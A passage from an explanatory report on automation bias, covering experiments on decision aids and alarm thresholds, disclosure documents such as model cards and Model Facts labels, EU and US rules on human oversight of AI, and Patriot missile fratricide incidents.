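The differences in commission errors were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. The last two versions differed by 14 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 50 points in that direction to 22 in the other.

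The result may also differ because all three aids supplied a diagnosis, which was the part that was wrong. Adding a list of actions did not remove any step at which a student might have discovered the mistake. In the icing experiment, a pilot with the status display still had to work out a response from the location of the ice, while feeling how the aircraft behaved. If this explanation is right, designers should worry less about the degree of automation than about whether the system takes over the judgement that would expose its errors.

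The most automated aid did affect checking in other ways. Students who used it accepted correct diagnoses about eight seconds faster than the others, although the diagnoses were the same. For the most complex faults, they tended to look at the necessary readings but skip the test actions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was correct. When all the students went back to working without an aid, those who had carried out the repairs themselves managed faults better than at the start of the experiment, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs had not improved.

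Despite these costs, the cabin's oxygen was out of range for less time with the most automated aid (103 seconds on average, compared with about 140 for the others), and the students had more attention left for their side tasks. A designer who chose a lower degree of automation to prevent commission errors would give up these benefits, and this experiment did not find that less automation prevented those errors.

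An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which used almost the same simulation, even found that operators checked more at the highest degree of automation. In that study, the system acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Manzey and colleagues point out that operators could not save time by confirming early, which may be why they used the time to check.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

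Many systems score how suspicious a case looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers can move the threshold without making the system any better at telling faults from normal conditions. Lowering it catches more faults but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

The two kinds of error affect different behaviour. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance. Reliance has a narrower meaning here than usual. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define it in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alarm. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it.

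A sensible operator's compliance would depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on silence would depend on how often silence is right. An invented program that screens 1,000 scans, of which 50 show cancer, illustrates how the threshold changes both:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 48 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Healthy scans marked | 190 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
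| Share of marks that are right | 20% | 65% |
| Share of unmarked scans that are healthy | 99.7% | 98.4% |

If a radiologist examines every marked scan and no others, the low threshold finds 13 more cancers but requires 184 more examinations. Four out of five marks are false at that threshold, so the radiologist may stop taking them seriously. If the radiologist properly examines 95% of marked scans with the high threshold but only 70% with the low one, the low threshold finds about 34 cancers and the high one about 33, so nearly all of the low threshold's advantage disappears.

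Experimental results differ on how separate compliance with alarms is from reliance on silence. In one pair of experiments with simulated drones, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) examined whether false alarms are worse than misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. In their 2007 work, misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both.

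If false alarms do spread distrust in this way, they make operators waste effort. With the low threshold, a radiologist who re-examined a fifth of the unmarked scans would read about 152 of them and find, on average, fewer than 0.5 cancers. With the high threshold, a radiologist who re-examined the same fraction would read 189 scans and find three cancers.

However, false alarms are not always the worse error. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), controllers did worse with an aid that tended to miss conflicts between aircraft than with one that tended to give false alarms, though the difference was marginal. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (Sanchez, 2006) found that people using a collision-warning system in a simulated farm vehicle trusted it less the more recently it had made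 an error. Two operators with the same system could therefore trust it differently because of when its errors occurred.

A low threshold makes most sense when operators can quickly dismiss a false alarm but would struggle to find a missed case on their own. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) tested this with 78 professional annotators anonymising videos. One group had no AI, one had a "restrained" AI that avoided false marks, and one had a "zealous" AI that avoided misses. The researchers told the two AI groups that an AI would make recommendations, but not how it was tuned. Annotators with the zealous AI finished sooner and missed less. When the researchers later removed the AI, the annotators who had used the restrained version showed a negative training effect. The annotators were paid by the hour and had no reason to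 rush, so people under more pressure might dismiss false marks less carefully.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Designers can also withhold the recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgement. The operator can then compare the two, and a disagreement is hard to overlook. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a term that also covers making people wait for the recommendation or ask for it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, counts such designs among the measures that reduce over-reliance in people.

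The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), compared three forcing designs with ordinary recommendations and explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that introduces one should therefore expect complaints. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so those who most need the designs may gain least from them.

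Forcing also takes time. An operator who has to judge every case does the whole task each time, so the system can improve the decision but can't speed it up. In an emergency like the pilots' stall, the operator may not have time to form an opinion first.

Another drawback of deciding first is that people may defend the answer they have already given. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the operator 75%, with two possible answers and independent mistakes. An operator who always follows the system makes ten commission errors in 100 cases and gets the other 90 right. If deciding first makes the operator keep their own answer in a random half of disagreements, commission errors fall to about six, but right decisions also fall to about 82. Deciding first improves accuracy only if the operator keeps their own answer mainly when the system is wrong.

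In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets and members of the public all answered before they received advice, and they seldom changed their answers afterwards. They may have been defending their first answers, but nobody saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether the order was responsible.

Deciding first does not stop people from abandoning correct judgements, either. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images and then saw an AI's output. According to the images' original labels, the output led them to correct 184 wrong decisions and abandon 59 right ones. When the researchers scored the 27 unambiguous images against an independent standard set by radiologists, people had corrected 61 wrong decisions and abandoned 40 right ones.

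Harmful changes made up 24% of all changes by one measure and 40% by the other. Part of the gap could come from the choice of images, but the comparison also suggests that errors in the answer key can make bad advice look good in this or any other experiment that scores people against imperfect labels.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose both prompts to reconsider, which they call reflection machines, and "defeaters", a philosophical term for considerations that undermine a belief. A display that gives the operator a specific reason to doubt the recommendation also discloses a limit of the system, so defeaters combine friction with disclosure.

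### Making it harder to say no

If operators can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill out a form to reject it, the interface slows them down at the wrong moment and encourages them to accept. The most automated aid tested in Berlin also made accepting easier, because it did the rest of the work for students who confirmed its diagnosis.

Beck and colleagues isolated the effect in an experiment with 2,784 people, who each checked one of the AI's emissions figures in each of ten tables. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the correct value. The researchers scored the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

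People who had to supply a value missed more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, which made up for this. They were slightly more accurate than the other group before statistical adjustment (68% against 66%) and about as accurate after it.

The extra step therefore made people more reluctant to reject anything, whether right or wrong. How much harm this does depends on the system's accuracy. If *p* is the share of figures that are right, the change in overall accuracy is:

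*p* × (fall in correct figures rejected) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in wrong figures accepted)

Only three of the seven figures were right, so *p* was 0.43, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the effects stayed the same size with a system that was right 90% of the time, the extra step would raise overall accuracy, because there would be more correct figures to protect. That gain would matter little where a missed error does far more damage than a needless correction.

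One table may have had a large influence. It contained a correct figure, but only someone familiar with the accounting rules would recognise that, and just 21% of participants accepted it. A person who thinks such a figure is wrong but has to enter a better one may look again and find none. The requirement to enter a replacement would then work partly as a second check and not only as a deterrent.

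Participants also needed knowledge that no change to the form could supply. They caught 82% of errors involving a mistyped digit, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the recommendations and another correct the ones they flag, so that rejecting a recommendation creates no extra work for the first group. A hospital could similarly let doctors reject a recommendation immediately and explain why later. It is an open question whether professionals respond to extra work as online workers do. Beck and colleagues ask, for example, whether loan officers would accept more AI recommendations if rejecting one required extra paperwork.

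The experiment also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but this did not affect how people handled the other seven. The early failure in the Berlin training had a much stronger effect, perhaps because students there soon found that their repair had failed. People checking emissions figures apparently received no such feedback, so they may not have known that the early figures were wrong.

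### Features that make a system seem competent

Explanations and adjustable settings make people more willing to adopt a system. *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems* (Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these features also affect what people learn about the subject. An operator who knows the subject less well is less likely to notice bad advice.

Researchers ran two online experiments with 1,055 people. In one, people chose films with the help of a recommender, which is not a workplace task but used the same features. In the other, they played a game in which diners split a restaurant bill and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish, with advice from a recommender called the Dining Guru. The researchers varied whether the aid explained its advice, whether people could adjust it, and whether its output contained added errors. Everyone took a test on film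 ratings or the game's strategy before and after the task.

The table shows how much each feature changed people's progress on the test, in standard deviations, compared with a plain aid that had no explanations, settings or added errors.

| Feature of the aid | Films | Restaurant game |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | −0.30 | −0.46 |
| Adjustable settings | −0.53 | −0.56 |
| Added errors | −0.39 | −0.48 |
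| Explanations and adjustable settings | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| All three | −0.31 | −0.58 |

People learned most from the plain aid, although Rodriguez and colleagues had expected explanations and control to help people learn. Explanations had only a marginally significant effect on film knowledge, but the other single features had significant effects in both experiments.

They conclude that features which make an aid look competent or persuasive can lead people to form false beliefs. The results support this only in part. Average scores on the film test fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, but scores on the game rose from 73.5% to 77.3%, so in the game the features mostly slowed learning. Adding errors also lowered scores, even though errors are unlikely to make an aid look competent.

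Adjustable settings may have misled people more simply, by changing which items they saw. Someone who sets a film recommender to show horror films sees many highly rated horror films, and may conclude that horror is the best-rated genre. Similarly, a technician who filters a fault-finding program to show only valve problems could come to think that most faults are in the valves.

How designers present a system may also matter. An earlier version of the restaurant game offered nearly the same features as a tool rather than as a named adviser, and people learned equally well with all versions of it. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that combining an apparent adviser with impressive features causes the problem. This is plausible, but they were comparing separate experiments with different participants.

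The tests measured knowledge rather than decisions, so the study doesn't show that people with explanations or settings followed more bad advice. It does give designers a reason to test what operators still know after using a system for some time, as well as how well they perform while it is working.

### Whether design can replace disclosure

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They see user engagement as the most promising target for intervention, because people who put more effort into checking recommendations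 are less complacent about wrong ones.

The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish many of their experiments on explanations. It also used "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, although a design that makes people check more does not necessarily improve their decisions. People can look at information without taking it in, as happened with the students in Berlin.

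The earlier example of the two diagnoses suggests why engagement alone may achieve little. In that example, the aid did well in ordinary cases and poorly in degraded ones. If the operator decides first, the operator and the aid will disagree in 32 cases out of 100, and the operator will know that one of them is wrong but not which one.

| Where they disagree | Disagreements per 100 cases | Aid is right |
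|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 22 | 86% |
| Degraded cases | 10 | 25% |
| All cases | 32 | 67% |

If operators don't know the error boundary, they still do best by always accepting the system's recommendation, so making their own decision first doesn't help. Knowing the boundary lets them keep their own decision in the degraded cases, which raises correct decisions from 86 to 91.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the interface. Operators can learn from disclosure when to prefer their own judgement to the system's recommendation, but a recommendation already on the screen may influence that judgement. Having operators decide before they see the recommendation protects their judgement.

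Software could replace disclosure where it can recognise the conditions in which the aid is weak. If the aid withheld its recommendation in all 20 degraded cases, operators would reach the same 91 right decisions without knowing where it is weak. They would still need to know that a blank screen means "no recommendation" rather than "nothing wrong", or the design would replace commission errors with omission errors. The software also can't withhold advice because of a fact it has no record of, such as a patient's untaken medicine, so doctors would still need to know which unrecorded facts matter.

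## Documents and laws that require disclosure

The developer who knows what a program can't take into account may never meet the doctors who use it, so the information has to reach them in several steps. The developer has to discover a limit and write it down, the seller has to give the document to the hospital, the hospital has to turn it into training or a note on the screen, and the doctor has to remember it when a recommendation appears. Information can be lost at each step, and most disclosure rules cover only the early ones.

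Some of a system's limits can't be disclosed because nobody has tested for them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational military models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. The paper recommends testing systems under different operational conditions and telling users where performance is poor. For example, a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different.

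They worry most about products built on language models. Developers advertise some of these for tasks as varied as identifying enemy units and sending commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. Unless operators are told clearly which tasks a system was tested on, they are likely to try it on others.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards as a standard place to record test results in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. Its nine sections are model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

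Three sections of a model card can help an operator judge when to doubt a recommendation. "Intended use" covers out-of-scope uses, with sample wording such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). "Factors" lists the groups of people, instruments and environments that might change the model's performance. "Quantitative analyses" gives results for each factor and for combinations of them, since a model can do well on women and on older people but badly on older women. A card completed this way would describe much of the error boundary.

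However, Mitchell and colleagues did not design the model card for operators. Their list of intended readers includes model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its output, but not, for example, a radiologist reading a scan. The card helps someone choose a model, which is a different task from deciding whether to believe its output about one patient.

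The evidence on how people use model cards is thin. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found them unevenly informative. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and adding these cards was moderately associated with more weekly downloads. The cards may have helped developers choose a model, but download counts don't measure whether anyone understood its limits better or made fewer errors with it.

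People interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) doubted that the standard format suited everyone. One called it "fantastic" for an engineer but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. Another wondered how many people would read all that information before starting work, since some turn to documentation only when they run into a problem. That habit is especially unhelpful with automation bias, because an operator who accepts a plausible wrong answer doesn't notice a problem and so has no reason to check the documentation.

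### A label for clinicians

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a one-page "Model Facts" label for the people who make clinical decisions. The idea came from a hospital project to predict which patients were likely to die during their stay. The team intended the model to prompt early conversations about the goals of care, but someone then wondered whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

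The team described an earlier model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma had done better because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A doctor who treated such patients less intensively because of the low score would have removed the cause of their good results. An accurate prediction could therefore be dangerous when used for a purpose the model's developers had not intended.

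An early version of the label for a sepsis model at Duke University shows how the format works. Sepsis is a dangerous, abnormal inflammatory response to infection.

| Part of the label | Entry for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Summary | Uses health-record data to estimate the probability that a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours |
| Validation and performance | AUROC of 0.882 on older patient records and 0.943 on later emergency-department visits; no results yet from live use |
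| Uses and directions | For choosing patients to evaluate further, and not for diagnosis; test on local data first |
| Warnings | Not trained or evaluated on intensive-care patients; trained only on the first episode of sepsis in a stay; gives no reasons for a high score |
| Discontinue use if | Staff raise concerns, or performance deteriorates |

The warnings are specific enough to act on. A nurse can see whether a patient is in intensive care or has already had sepsis during this stay, and knows from the warnings that the score is untested in those cases.

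The performance figures are much less useful to the nurse. AUROC measures how well the software's scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it. Sendak and colleagues write that it gives a clinician who receives an alert "no actionable guidance", partly because it ignores how common the condition is. Duke's software showed patients in red when their score passed 60%, and about one in five patients above that threshold had sepsis. A nurse who knows this will expect about four in five red alerts to be false, which can't be worked out from the AUROC of 0.943 alone. Sendak and colleagues' published example label also includes the share of alerts that are right.

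Sendak and colleagues present the Model Facts label as a starting point that still needs rigorous testing. They contrast it with "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and harms and which researchers have tested in several randomised trials. A comparable trial of Model Facts could give the label to half of a group of nurses and compare how the two halves respond to scores for intensive-care patients.

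They also do not specify where the label should appear. If a hospital texts a doctor about a high-risk patient, the doctor may not realise that a model produced the alert, and so has no reason to look for a label. Clinicians and AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information available whenever the system was in use, preferably inside the software, and warned that people might otherwise ignore or misunderstand it. They also described a language barrier between developers and clinicians, and suggested using familiar statistical terms such as false positives.

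Few clinicians are likely to have such a document. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that model cards are not yet in wide use and that clinicians lack training, time and relevant information from manufacturers. It recommends mandatory documentation similar to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. This would get the information to hospitals but would not give clinicians more time to read it.

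### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical products. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the two most relevant articles.

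Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. A provider that followed the requirement on circumstances closely would describe the error boundary as far as it knew it. Being complete can conflict with being concise, though, because a full list of failures may be too long for anyone to remember.

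Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

A provider could meet one duty and fail the other. If a hospital files excellent instructions in its purchasing department, the provider has satisfied Article 13, but the radiologists have learned nothing. If the software permanently displays a reminder that people tend to over-rely on AI, the provider could offer this as compliance with the part of Article 14 on automation bias, even though the reminder describes none of the system's failures and such general warnings have a poor record of reducing over-reliance.

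Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an operator can be competent in radiology without knowing where a particular program fails. These articles also set no maximum rate of commission errors.

A regulator could still try to demand evidence of how well operators catch errors. Article 9 requires providers to test that high-risk systems comply with the Act's requirements, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee those systems effectively. Arguably, a provider can confirm effective oversight only by giving operators some wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. But neither article mentions such a trial, and a provider might argue that checking the controls and the manual is enough.

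Technical standards could settle what providers must disclose. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management at AI providers, and were still developing the rest.

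One paragraph of Article 14 changes the decision procedure for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. An inspector can check whether two people signed, but not how carefully they examined the match. Separate verification matters because, in Skitka's experiment, students working in pairs followed about as many wrong instructions as those working alone.

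### Later dates and gaps in coverage

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

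Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic program in 2029 that Articles 13 and 14 do not cover, although medical-device law has its own requirements for instructions. The European Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

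The amendments weakened the duty to educate staff. Article 4 formerly required organisations to take measures to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". It now requires measures to support the development of AI literacy, and organisations need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers said the old duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. An employer could presumably comply by offering a course, regardless of how much staff learned from it.

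The amendments strengthened disclosure in one respect. Information is often lost when one company builds a product from another's system. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now tell that company about any "known limitations and failure modes" relevant to meeting the Act's requirements. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

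### Military crews

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover those used by an air-defence crew. The closest international commitment is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". Under the declaration, this training is meant to help them make sound judgements about when to use the systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

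The declaration goes further than Article 13, because handing a crew a manual would not be enough. But it is based on the assumption that understanding a system's limits will reduce automation bias, and the case of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine suggests that it may not. The declaration is also not legally binding. A state could report how many soldiers had completed a course, but no outside body would test what they had understood or how often they followed a wrong identification.

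In May 2025, a United Nations group negotiating on autonomous weapons produced a draft text that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Under this wording, states could change the interface or the procedure as well as the training. Detecting automation bias would also require someone to measure it. The phrase "as much as possible" sets no minimum standard for states to meet.

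### Health care in the United States

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software for clinicians does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. One condition is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms, does not qualify for this exemption and still counts as a device.

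The statute sets the conditions for the exemption, and the FDA's guidance, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets them. The disclosure condition concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. A developer can meet it by showing the reasons and data behind each recommendation, without proving that busy doctors look at them. Experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that doctors who do look will catch more errors.

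A separate federal rule required developers of certified health-record software, from January 2025, to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's intended patients and users, settings where it should not be used, its known limitations and measures of its performance, so the rule in effect required a model card. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a plan to reduce regulation.

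An inspector could check compliance with the 31-item rule by opening the software and looking for each item. This makes the rule easy to enforce, but a hospital could pass even if no clinician had ever opened the page with the items.

### Requiring proof from operators

A stricter approach would be to make developers show that operators can catch the system's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, recommends this along with several kinds of disclosure. The society represents more than 3,000 psychologists, engineers and other specialists in how people use technology, but its recommendations have no legal force.

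Developers would have to tell users about any known limits on the conditions in which a system works. In safety-critical uses, the system would also have to explain its recommendations and show its confidence and the reliability of its data. Developers would have to train operators, provide evidence that the training works on people new to the system, and retrain operators after every software update. The society also wants developers to be liable for a system's performance, because operators often have a limited understanding of what it can do.

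Its seventh recommendation would require representative users to test a system in realistic conditions before anyone uses it in safety-critical work. The developer would have to demonstrate that these users can detect the system's failures and take over in time to avoid an accident, even when they are distracted or not very alert.

A 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires designers to test automation in its failure modes as well as in normal operation. A separate rule in the standard requires a realistic test with representative users, to ensure that the automation does not harm their performance or add to their workload. HFES explicitly combines the two requirements, but under the FAA standard a designer might never test how users perform when the automation fails.

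| Rule | Information supplied | Operators understand it | Fewer errors | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Required | Instructions must be comprehensible to the deployer | Not required | Compare the instructions with the list in the article |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Partly | Provider must make it possible | An aim, with no set level | Test operators' knowledge, or stage failures |
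| EU AI Act, Article 4 as amended | Not required | Employer must support learning | Not required | Look for a course or similar measure |
| Political Declaration | Through training | Expected | An aim, with no set level | No inspector; a state could test its own crews |
| US rule on health-record tools | Required | Not required | Not required | Open the software and look for the 31 items |
| HFES recommendations | Recommended | Training must be shown to work | Operators must detect failures in time | Run trials with staged failures |

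The society's statement calls for systems to be at least as safe as manual work both where they are reliable and where they are not, which may be too strict if taken literally. The AI in the British breast-screening study would not meet that standard, because readers caught fewer of the cancers it missed when they used it than when they worked alone. Neither would the aid in Skitka's first experiment, although the students did better with it overall. A more practical rule might weigh the harm from failures against the benefit in other cases, and set an absolute limit only for errors that could kill many people.

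Trials of this kind need a lot of data. Suppose operators follow 20% of a system's wrong recommendations, and a developer believes that a new warning display would cut this to 10%. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

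If each operator saw one wrong recommendation, the trial would need nearly 400 operators. If each saw ten, it would need about 40 if every response were independent, but one person's responses tend to be similar, so it would need more than 40. Ten failures in a short session would also teach operators to be wary, as staged failures did in Berlin, so the trial would underestimate how often they follow wrong advice in ordinary work. The trial would need to include correct recommendations too, so that the developer could measure appropriate reliance as well as commission errors.

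Few developers could repeat such a trial for every update. A regulator might require one before the first sale and another when an update changes the conditions in which the system fails, but the second would depend on the developer finding out about the change.

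## What accidents show about operators' understanding

Accident investigations can sometimes show what people do when the danger is real, which trials with staged failures can't. The better investigations also establish what instructors had told the operators and what the operators believed when they made the mistake.

The systems in these accidents are control systems, not recommenders. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car, and the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, can fire without an order unless someone stops it. A radiologist reading a program's grade doesn't have to watch a machine act for hours or take over from it within seconds, so findings about those difficulties apply poorly to recommenders. Findings about labels apply better, because the Patriot also labels the objects on its radar. In its semi-automatic mode, the person who must authorise each launch has to decide whether to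 believe the label, much as the radiologist decides whether to believe the grade.

### A Tornado labelled as a missile

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew's display had shown an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Patriot's computer compared each object's flight profile with stored criteria. These were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

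The computer also used whether an object replied to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a request for an aircraft to identify itself. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot crew knew there had been no reply, but this gave them no independent check on the computer, which had already counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile.

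American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in perceived self-defence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an assessment that a US Army general requested after the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, found that a series of tests had shown the Patriot mislabelling objects, but that this information never reached operators' training or procedures. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's Patriot culture was one of "trusting the system without question". Hawley leaves open whether nobody told the users about the problem or they heard about it and did little.

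The crew therefore lacked a disclosure they needed. But several other facts might also have stopped the launch:

| Fact that might have stopped the launch | Why the crew did not act on it |
|---|---|
| The computer could mistake aircraft for missiles | Their training did not cover it |
| The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed | Even the Tornado's crew did not know |
| The wider air picture suggested a friendly aircraft | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
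| The label would probably change if they waited | Their instructors had taught them to engage early |

A general warning about mislabelling would have given the crew a reason to doubt the display but no way to tell whether it was wrong. A more specific warning might have been that a friendly aircraft with failed IFF can look like a missile as it descends, and that the crew should watch for a change of path. The British board thought the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing.

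The crew may not have had time to wait. The board says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so even a well-informed crew might have fired.

An accuracy figure could have made Patriot crews more likely to overtrust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. A crew who knew only this record would have had good reason to trust the system. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile, so even very rare mislabelling was likely to endanger some aircraft. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units destroyed friendly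 aircraft.

### An order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement led to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 and its pilot.

Radar interference created a false track, which the system labelled a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

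Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director needed to know what the system was about to do, and the best place to show this was on the screen as the director gave the order. Information about the Patriot's accuracy would not have corrected the mistake. Requiring a separate command to fire would have given commanders the chance they wanted to review the decision, whether or not the director remembered the mode.

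The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. The order prevented further commission errors, just as the hypothetical operator does by rejecting every recommendation, and it did no harm only because no more missiles came.

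The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to query the system about a doubtful label. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. These mistakes are weak evidence against disclosure, because the crews may not have learned much from the training. Before one of those tests, Hawley's team watched the unit complete its scheduled training without reaching the required performance. The Defense Science Board had recommended practice with "unbriefed surprises", which would resemble the staged failures in the Berlin experiments.

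### Similar automation in the Navy

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot with AEGIS, the US Navy's system for defending ships. Both can identify a threat and fire without human input, and both let a person halt the engagement. But Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, while the Navy had several qualified sailors take part in identifying each object. The sailors could identify objects manually even when AEGIS was in an autonomous mode.

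A 1991 Navy training manual also warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not reply. This is the kind of instruction that the Political Declaration calls for. But the manual added that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Patriot crew who followed that advice might well have shot down the Tornado too.

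Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army built a bias towards the machine into its organisation, while the Navy built in a bias towards people. Their documents support this description of the two services but don't show which approach causes fewer accidents, because ships and land batteries have different missions and the comparison includes no accident rates.

### Correct data on the Vincennes

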